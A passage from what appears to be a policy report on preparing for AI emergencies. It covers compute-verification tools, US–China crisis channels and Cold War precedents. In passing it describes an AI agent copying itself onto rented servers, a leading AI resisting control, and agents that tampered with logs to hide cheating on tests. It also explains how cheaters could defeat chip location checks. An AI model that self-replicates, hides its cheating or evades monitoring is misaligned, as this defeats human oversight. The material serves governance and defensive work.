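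The extra axis could change the ratings for cutting off computing power, for example. Suppose the AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers has reached some in a rival country. If the two governments are talking to each other, both shut down the affected servers, and the ratings stay at 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects. If they are racing to develop AI, the rival might keep its servers running and use the interruption to pull ahead. The agent would survive there, so effectiveness might fall to 1. Side effects might rise to 3, because a one-week cut-off could lead to years of faster and less careful development.

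Suppose the other four ratings stay the same. The cut-off now counts in two scenarios out of five in talks and one out of five in a race. The combined score is 0.3, not much lower than the original 0.4, but the cut-off has failed in the scenario where it was most effective. Planners would therefore do better to report the two scores separately and to be wary of any capability if either score is low.

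The ratings also cover the side effects of using a capability but not of having it. A rival whose companies rent servers abroad could regard a government's new power to cut them off as a weapon, even if the government never used it. China would have some reason to see it that way after the November chip rule. A second rating, for the side effects of preparing, would cover these effects.

Adding rivals' reactions would take more work, because racing and talks each need a yes-or-no axis, which turns eight scenarios per class into 32. The full table already has 65 × 28 = 1,820 pairings, with up to five ratings in each. Re-rating only the capabilities whose effects cross borders would take less work. Even then, rivals' reactions would differ somewhat from the other axes, because a badly handled cut-off could itself start the race.

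### Comparing AI Scenarios 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by the British Government Office for Science, includes relations between states. It describes five possible worlds and scores each from 1 to 5 on six scales, one of which is global cooperation. On that scale, Augmented Growth scores 5, Slow Burn 3, Open Frontier 2, and Transformation Economy and Take-Off both score 1.

Similar warnings about AI lead to more cooperation in Augmented Growth than in Take-Off. In Augmented Growth, dangerous AI incidents prompt the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to agree on safety standards, but other countries comply only partly and suspicion of cheating grows. In Take-Off, an arms race is under way, and people dismiss signs that the leading AI system is resisting control. Even a score of 5, the top of the scale, does not mean that racing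 has stopped, since strategic competition and military uses of AI continue.

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five worlds and leaves out any UK policy response, so that officials can test their own policies in each one. It does not rank capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues compared their library of crisis scenarios with the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two of them, though the library fits Take-Off better than Slow Burn. They did not check whether the capabilities would still work in those worlds.

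The next step would be to rate the same capability in a cooperative world and in a competitive one. Augmented Growth and Take-Off are a poor pair for this because AI is also far more powerful in Take-Off, which could explain any difference in the ratings. Transformation Economy is closer to Augmented Growth, with the same score for AI progress and nearly the same for security, but its low score for cooperation mostly reflects British dependence on American companies, not a race between governments. It would be better to write a second version of Augmented Growth in which the same incidents lead governments to race, and to start by rating the capabilities that depend most on other countries, such as joint action, containment and verification.

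## Verification tools built before there is an agreement

Verification means checking whether a state or company keeps to a rule. A government needs a rival's consent to check the rival's data centres, but it can develop most of the tools alone, years before talks begin. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most proposed checks concern these chips and the buildings that house them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, split the task in two. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state claims it is, and that the state isn't doing any other large-scale computing in known or hidden data centres.

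Verification tools fall into four stages of readiness. An idea exists only on paper. A prototype works in a laboratory, among people who want it to work. An adversarially tested tool is one that people who know the design have tried hard to defeat, and the result has been published. A deployable kit includes enough devices for the job, written procedures, and trained inspectors who can start within weeks. If a policy window lasts only a few months, negotiators can rely only on tools at or near the last stage.

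### How the main methods work

A chip registry is a database of the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip above a certain performance level. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the high-speed memory they need. Chips already in circulation are harder to register. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

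*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a cheap way to test a chip registry. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, would pick serial numbers at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips to another country would struggle to get them back in time.

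A chip location check estimates where a chip is from how long it takes to answer a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it, so another chip can't answer in its place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer 4 milliseconds after sending the message, the signal has covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. An owner can add a delay, but this only makes the chip look farther away, which doesn't help someone who has to prove it is in Singapore. A cheater would do better to take over the server, or to use a private line that is faster than the ordinary connections on which the estimate is based. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100 chips, and that a network of servers would cost between $2.5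 million and $12.5 million a year.

Power meters and network taps monitor a data centre without relying on its chips. A meter shows roughly how hard the chips are working, and inspectors can compare this with the work the operator has declared. A network tap intercepts the data passing along a cable, so companies may worry that it would copy their secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that gives inspectors only a hash of each piece of data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the data changes, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. The operator keeps the data and, if inspectors later ask about a particular item, has to submit data that matches the hash to a secure facility, which runs the checks without showing the inspectors the contents.

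Such a device would make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, as long as somebody also made sure there were no untapped cables. It would not directly prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A matching hash shows that the operator hasn't altered the data, but not that the computation was what the operator said it was. To check the computation, inspectors can re-run a sample, such as a short stretch of training from a recorded starting point. They can't repeat a whole training run and compare the results because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs from different random starting points produce different models. Even a short stretch may come out slightly differently, because computers round numbers.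 *DiFR* (2025) gives the example that (a + b) + c may not exactly equal a + (b + c), so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the result. A cheat could try to hide within that margin of error. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes how to remove this margin for inference, the everyday running of a trained model, by recording details such as the exact model and how many requests the chip was handling at once.

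Sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If the operator falsifies one record in ten thousand, the chance falls to 27%. Sampling therefore suits rules that a state could break only by cheating on a large scale.

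Engineers have started to build these systems. Amodo, a hardware firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a testbed at another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team (people who try to break the system) controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The companies are describing their own work, but adversarial testing requires a red team with that much independence.

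Inspectors can also visit a data centre, count the chips and check their serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as established and highly effective, but expensive. A determined smuggler can still deceive the inspectors. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on instead of relying on the stickers.

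Inspectors also need to know which buildings to visit. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, argue that the search for hidden sites will be the first part of an agreement to fail if dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips.

Employees may know about a hidden site, or about banned research that power meters would not detect. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to set up, though how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that AI systems will take over some AI research, which would leave fewer employees to report violations.

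In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also forbid employers to retaliate against them. The bill would do little for an engineer who wants to report a secret data centre in China from inside the country, because the Chinese authorities would probably treat the report as espionage. An agreement would have to oblige each government to protect people who report that government's violations.

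A method's stage depends on who has to trust the results. These are rough judgements for late 2026:

| Method | For enforcing US export controls | For an agreement with China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Idea | Idea |
| Location checks | In commercial use, with little published adversarial testing | Prototype, but one side controls it |
| Power and network monitoring | Not in use | Prototype under construction |
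| Re-running samples | Not in use | Prototype, with adversarial testing under way |
| On-site inspection | Deployable | Idea, with models from nuclear arms control |
| Whistleblowers | Near deployable if the bill becomes law | Idea |

This is still progress since 2024, when Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced a long list of possible mechanisms, most of which nobody was building. But Baker and colleagues think states could probably still get around the methods that rely on chips and monitoring devices.

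An agreement wouldn't have to wait for the best tools. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which owners would have to keep in monitored facilities. The parties would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, and as these improved, owners could use their chips more freely and with fewer inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could switch those chips off and verify that they stayed off. Poor tools would therefore make an agreement more expensive but not necessarily impossible. A government that had to leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle would be less likely to sign.

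*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this cost. In the model, two countries can sustain a pause in AI development as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, and the other would have less time to respond. With matched safety research that both sides can verify, the pause is sustainable until month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. The model can't be trusted to a tenth of a month, but it is plausible that research on cheaper monitoring would let a pause last longer.

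### The conflict between checking and secrecy

Monitoring can also be too revealing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspectors who can count the missiles at a base also learn where the missiles are and how well the base is defended, which would help the other side attack it. Suppose that detecting cheating requires at least 6 units of access to a country's military sites, but the country can safely allow only 4. Then no level of monitoring is acceptable to both sides, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

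Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three rivalries: the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, the great-power competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. A weakness of the argument is that a government that doesn't want limits can always claim to be protecting its secrets. Better tools won't produce an agreement with such a government, though they would make the excuse less convincing.

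If the access needed to detect cheating also exposes secrets, a useful verification tool either detects cheating with less access or makes the same access less dangerous. With AI, those secrets include trained models, training methods, customers' data, and the locations and weak points of data centres.

Human inspectors are probably the worst option by this standard, since nobody can make them forget what they have seen. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that software can reveal much less. Both sides can examine a program line by line before it runs and confirm that it will pass on only the result. OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated this with the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic. The three organisations inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, none of which had to reveal its data to the others. This method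 also protects the inspectors' secrets. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may contain dangerous information, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

The demonstration relied on security features already built into commercial chips. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for ordinary commercial models but not for state secrets, because their designers never meant them to withstand attacks by the US or China. For state secrets, he suggests a secure data centre that both sides oversee. The operator would submit the data and the verifier's tests would run there, without either side seeing the other's material. Cankaya and colleagues' device also protects both sides. A simple optical splitter on the cable that carries the hashes to the inspectors gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm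 that the inspectors are getting the right hashes and nothing else.

Location checks keep the model and its data secret, but reveal roughly where the chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That reveals little about a large data centre that satellites can already see, but it could expose a small military one. A registry with street addresses would reveal more. Whistleblowers are the least predictable, since an employee who reports a violation could also reveal almost anything else.

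Hashing and re-running samples under joint supervision protect secrets best but are far from ready to use, while inspection, the method governments know best, reveals the most secrets. Early research on hashing and re-running is therefore more valuable than it would be if secrecy didn't matter.

### What satellites and seismometers suggest

People who want to build verification tools early often claim the tools will be useful whether states compete or cooperate. Avellar and Grunewald, for example, say that checks developed for export controls could later help monitor international agreements. Two Cold War technologies partly support this idea.

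The US began photographing the Soviet Union from space in 1960, to count Soviet missiles and find targets. The Soviet government called this espionage, and in 1962 it asked the United Nations to declare it illegitimate. It dropped the demand the following year, by which time it had its own spy satellites. Under the SALT agreements of 1972, each country used its own "national technical means", mainly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with these or hide their weapons from them.

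The negotiators capped missile launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, because satellite cameras could count them. The cameras could not count the warheads inside a missile, and both countries went on to add thousands more. A verification tool that is ready in time can therefore determine what an agreement covers as well as whether it happens. If location checks are the only working tool when US–China talks begin, negotiators may agree on a rule that governs where chips are but does little to limit how people use them.

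Seismic monitoring took much longer. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to detect nuclear tests, and underground explosions soon proved hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The US responded with a research programme, Project Vela, which helped to equip about 120 seismic stations around the world. The 1963 test ban treaty still left out underground tests, partly because the American and Soviet governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. An international group of scientists started planning a global network in 1976. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force. The comprehensive test ban followed in 1996, almost four decades after the Geneva meeting.

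The stations were useful throughout, both to geologists and to American intelligence, which wanted to know about Soviet tests. Decades of preparation also made a test ban much easier to verify, but the ban has still not come into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, with some senators doubting that anyone could verify it. The monitoring network has since detected all of North Korea's announced tests.

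These two examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and biological weapons are a less encouraging case. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiations on how to verify the treaty that bans them, the US rejected the draft verification agreement. It argued that the proposed inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, which is almost exactly the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Biology laboratories are harder to check than missile silos because they are smaller and can have many purposes. Satellites could spot the largest AI data centres as easily as silos, but what goes on inside them is as hard to judge from outside as the work of a laboratory.

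The four decades between Geneva and the test ban also suggest that verification can take a long time to prepare. Engineers can build a network tap much faster than a worldwide seismic network, but the Joint Verification Experiment suggests that rival governments may need to try a tool together before they rely on it.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are the best current test of whether a tool can serve both purposes. In talks, they could confirm that a state's chips are in the monitored facilities where it declared them. In a race, they help the US keep its best chips away from China, and their development is being funded for this purpose.

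Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July version, would have accepted physical audits and certificates from American operators as well as electronic checks. An August version gave the Commerce Department a year to require location verification before export. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Super Micro indictment had come out the week before, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that it gave the effort new urgency.

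The sponsors then turned to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By November, the Senate had added the Act and two other measures against China's chip supply to its version of the bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the final text. The Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of early December, Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, so the Act was not law.

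Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, the company announced that it would require many foreign firms that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Jensen Huang was then back as chief executive after 11 days and about to face Congress. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the software as an open-source program on the customer's servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The company says it already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how audits will establish a chip's location.

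China began objecting early. In August 2025, just after its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game*, accused Washington of turning commercial hardware into a tool for surveillance and control. It cited reports that US authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, and warned that buyers would look elsewhere.

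Later official statements were broader. In April 2026, after the House committee had approved several export-control bills, the Chinese commerce ministry promised "resolute and necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies if the bills became law, according to Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). In November the foreign ministry called the new chip rule economic coercion, as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Neither statement was specifically about location checks, so it is hard to tell whether the government objects to the technique itself or mainly to what the US uses it for.

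### Would China trust a tool built for export controls?

A country will probably be less willing to accept a verification tool in an agreement if a rival has already used it to compete with them. An American company receives the data from Fleet Intelligence, and American law can require the company to hand it over, even though the program that collects the data is public. Chinese officials may also fear that a chip which reports its location could be made to stop working. *The Chip Security Act*, the CAIS Action Fund's defence of the bill, says that the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring them, so a chipmaker could still add one.

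Export officials also want to hide from smugglers how they detect diverted chips, while a rival government in a treaty would want to see the whole design of a check before accepting its results. A well-designed check can mostly satisfy both, because its security can depend on secret keys and unpredictably timed requests even if everything else about it is public.

The Soviet Union tried to outlaw spy satellites but later came to rely on them. Each country controlled its own satellites and could use them without the other's cooperation. Suspicion of location checks may not fade in the same way, because a check depends on hardware that one country designed and may have placed in the other's data centres. To make the checks more like the satellites, each side could run its own servers and time the chips' replies itself, and the system could cover Chinese chips as well as American ones.

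This would still leave the keys inside the chips. A chip's maker could put the same key in a second chip, which could then answer location checks in place of the first after the first was moved to a secret site. Inspectors can't easily rule this out by examining the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Their own design avoids the problem because the two sides never have to trust the same processor, which is a stronger safeguard than openness alone. This approach works for network taps because they sit outside the chips, but not for location checks, which need the chip's key.

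The damage to trust also has limits. China's anger about chip controls did not prevent the modest agreements that Trump and Xi reached in the autumn of 2026, while the Chip Security Act was moving through Congress. A deal that put American verification equipment in Chinese data centres would require much more trust, and nothing so far has tested whether that anger would prevent one.

Location checks therefore look useful for a race but of limited use for talks. The reverse seems true of network taps and re-running, so a government that expects a race may be tempted to leave them to others. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues against this, recommending that even a national project to build human-level AI include a verification team, so that the government could change course and negotiate a delay. Starting this work early is valuable even if talks are unlikely, because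 it keeps that option open.

These tools could also be useful domestically. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had interfered with logs to hide their cheating on OpenAI's tests. A separate device that recorded hashes of everything entering and leaving a data centre would give investigators a record that was much harder for such agents to alter. Outside evaluators could also re-run samples to help confirm that a lab had tested the same model it was using. Neither use requires China's agreement, and both would test the equipment with real operators and, occasionally, against AI systems trying to get around it.

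Domestic use wouldn't show a Chinese engineer that the equipment was safe to install. Chinese experts would have to attack the designs themselves to learn that, and they could do this before there is a treaty. In 1986, two years before the official Joint Verification Experiment, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. An equivalent for AI could start with a published design, a few servers running nothing secret, and engineers from both countries trying to cheat.

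## Crisis channels between rival governments

A crisis channel, or hotline, is a standing line of communication between rival governments for use in an emergency, with agreed users and procedures. A government can develop most verification tools alone, but a crisis channel works only if the rival answers. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Its value in an AI race would depend on which parts of it they build and whether those parts keep working when relations are bad.

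### The parts of a channel

The physical line is usually the easiest part to provide. Its value became obvious during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. A line can fail because someone cuts it or the emergency itself disables it. AI makes the second danger more serious, since an agent inside a communications network might block or forge messages. A channel for AI incidents therefore needs a backup on separate equipment and a way to confirm who is sending, such as codes that both sides keep on paper.

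Each government also has to name the people who may use the line and give them authority to speak. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations to the US–China AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 were mismatched, with the US sending technical experts while China's side included political and foreign-policy officials. A channel needs both kinds of people on call at any hour, because a diplomat may not know which servers to disconnect and an engineer can't assure the other government that an attack was unintended.

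Rival governments save time in a crisis if they have already agreed on message types, because officials don't have to draft from nothing while translators argue over words. The basic types would be a warning that one's own system may have caused harm, a question about whether the other side is responsible for something, an answer, and an update. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, adopted after Chernobyl, lists what a government must report, including the time and place of the accident, its likely cause and the weather. An AI version could cover which company runs the system, whether it is still running, which network addresses it has used, and what the other side should do to protect itself.

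A duty to notify commits a government to warn others even when the warning is embarrassing. The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl explosion until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The weakness of any such duty is that the government with something to hide usually decides whether the event must be reported.

A written agreement cannot guarantee that governments will make a habit of answering. Operators of the Moscow–Washington line have built that habit by exchanging test messages every hour, often harmless passages of literature. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that American calls on hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

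### What a message can change

Suppose an AI system from country A shuts down a power station in country B, and B has to decide whether to retaliate. If A didn't intend the harm, both countries would rather avoid a fight, but B can't see A's intentions. A can tell B that the harm was unintended, but it would have every reason to send the same message after a deliberate attack. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender. Such a message is persuasive only to the extent that the two sides' interests overlap.

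As an invented example, suppose B initially sees a 50% chance that the shutdown was an accident, and will hold back if its estimate rises above 70%. If a deliberate attacker would always claim an accident, B learns nothing from the claim and its estimate stays at 50%. But suppose A also stops the system, hands over the addresses it used and offers to answer technical questions, and that only one deliberate attacker in five would do all this. B's estimate then rises to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, and B holds back. If B had started at 20%, the same steps would raise its estimate to only about 56%, and it would retaliate.

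A channel can therefore work without trust as long as both governments want to avoid the same clash. An American participant in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) described the AI dialogue as resting on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. When A does want the clash, sharing information can't settle the conflict, though A may still use a channel to keep an attack from escalating. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that Russia had notified the US shortly beforehand through the two countries' nuclear risk reduction channels. The notice didn't protect Dnipro, but it made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

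### The Cold War hotline and the accidents agreement

The US and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum that created their hotline in Geneva on 20 June 1963. The short text reserves the link for emergencies, makes each government responsible for the equipment on its own territory, and requires prompt delivery of any message to the head of government. An annex specifies a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier. The memorandum doesn't define an emergency or require either side to send anything.

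The hotline was almost four years old when the US and Soviet governments first used it heavily, during the Six-Day War of June 1967 between their allies in the Middle East. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, later recalled that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and that he had to tell his staff to connect it to the White House. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria, and the US moved its fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

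The message about the aircraft is the strongest argument for having a channel in a hostile period, because it removed a possible misunderstanding within hours and with very little effort. Kosygin's threat is harder to classify. It raised tension for some hours and might have reached Washington by other means, but Johnson also learned from it which Israeli action could bring the Soviet Union into the war.

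The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War added a duty to notify. Article 2 requires each country to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make the weapon harmless. Article 3 extends the duty to notify to unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems and to signs of interference with those systems. Article 5 lets either country ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident, and Article 6 makes the hotline the main route for urgent messages.

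The phrase about a risk of war is open to interpretation. On 9 November 1979, someone loaded a training program into an American warning computer, and for several minutes the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Arguably, Article 3 didn't apply, because no sensor had detected anything. Days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter to complain of the danger. An equivalent duty for AI should probably cover false alarms and near misses that the other side is likely to hear about anyway.

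No accidental detonation ever tested the main article of the 1971 agreement, so its effect is hard to judge. However, narrow duties of this kind have lasted well. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the US in February 2023, its foreign ministry promised to keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Russia dropped obligations it found burdensome, such as inspections, but kept this one because it protected Russia from a mistaken American response.

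### The message of 2016 and the unanswered call of 2023

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended these arrangements to cyber incidents. The White House said the two countries would send notifications through their existing nuclear risk reduction centres, connect their computer emergency teams, and set up a secure voice line between the US cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. The arrangement had designated users and an office staffed around the clock, which is more than the US and China have announced for AI.

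American press reports say that the Obama administration used the system on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, to warn Russia against interfering with the vote. Officials reportedly described the reply as non-committal. In December, Obama said he had seen no further tampering with the election process after he confronted Putin in person in September. But WikiLeaks kept publishing emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until the election. Russia may have held back from voting machines because of the warnings, or it may never have planned to alter votes. Because the interference was deliberate, there was no misunderstanding to clear up, and the administration could do little more with the channel than deliver a threat.

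On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina that the US said was spying and China said was a civilian airship. According to a Pentagon statement on 7 February, the US asked immediately afterwards for a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal on 9 February, calling the shootdown irresponsible and saying the US had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation between the two militaries.

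During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, China chose not to answer an existing crisis line that connected the right officials. It had already cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The US also cut contact over the balloon by postponing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing. Military contacts resumed only after Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in November 2023.

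China does take some calls when relations are bad. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, told the Senate in 2021 that he had spoken to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. He assured his counterpart that none was coming. Chinese leaders wanted that information, whereas in 2023 the balloon was already down and talking might have looked like acceptance. This fits the bargaining logic fairly well, although two sets of calls are not much evidence.

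The refusal matters for the invented example of three preparations because a crisis channel's value in a race depends mostly on whether the rival answers. In that example, the channel yielded 5 in a race, more than any other option. If the rival answers only half the time and an unanswered call is worth nothing, the figure falls to 2.5. The channel then has the highest expected value only if the chance of talks is below about 0.27, instead of below 0.5.

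### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The channel grew out of a dialogue that had lapsed once before. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, the two governments held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Chen (2026) reported in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that, by early September, officials were preparing the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. Bessent led the American side and, according to Berkowitz, worked on the channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

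The White House announced the result late on 25 September in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
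| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in name probably matters little in practice, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Still, the two governments need one definition of the incidents the channel covers. Without one, an official who wanted to keep quiet could argue that an ordinary program that misbehaved was not "super intelligence".

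Each text covers the channel in a single sentence. Fakti's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* (2026) notes that the published information omits the format, the institutions and the procedures. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In terms of the five parts, the two leaders agreed to set up a line but left its users, message types and any duty to notify for later.

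It is especially unclear who would operate the line. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, while several Chinese technology and planning agencies supported the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Treasury now leads for the US, and it isn't an obvious place to keep engineers on call overnight. AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the same summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. If an AI agent got into a military network, officials would have to know which of the two lines to use.

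In New York on 10 November, Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text the Treasury released, describes a direct channel through which either nation can promptly alert the other to serious incidents "involving its models". As described, the channel allows each country to warn the other but doesn't oblige it to. It's also unclear which incidents the phrase "its models" covers, because Chinese companies publish many models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country used one to attack an American bank, it's unclear whether China would have anything to report.

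The Chinese state news agency's account of the same speech, Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), mentions the dialogue but not the channel. The omission may not be significant, since the article is short and covers several speakers. A commentary from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains more generally that the lack of a clear public agenda has left the US to shape many of the proposed topics.

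The main result on AI from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November was their understanding about human involvement in military decisions. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), Trump told reporters on Friday that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Neither the Reuters report in The Straits Times nor Rediff's account of the meeting mentions the incident channel. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was open or named the office that would answer it.

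### What companies must report first

Even a perfect hotline would be of little use if officials didn't know that an incident had happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He expects this to require dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. He thinks a likely trigger for contact would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

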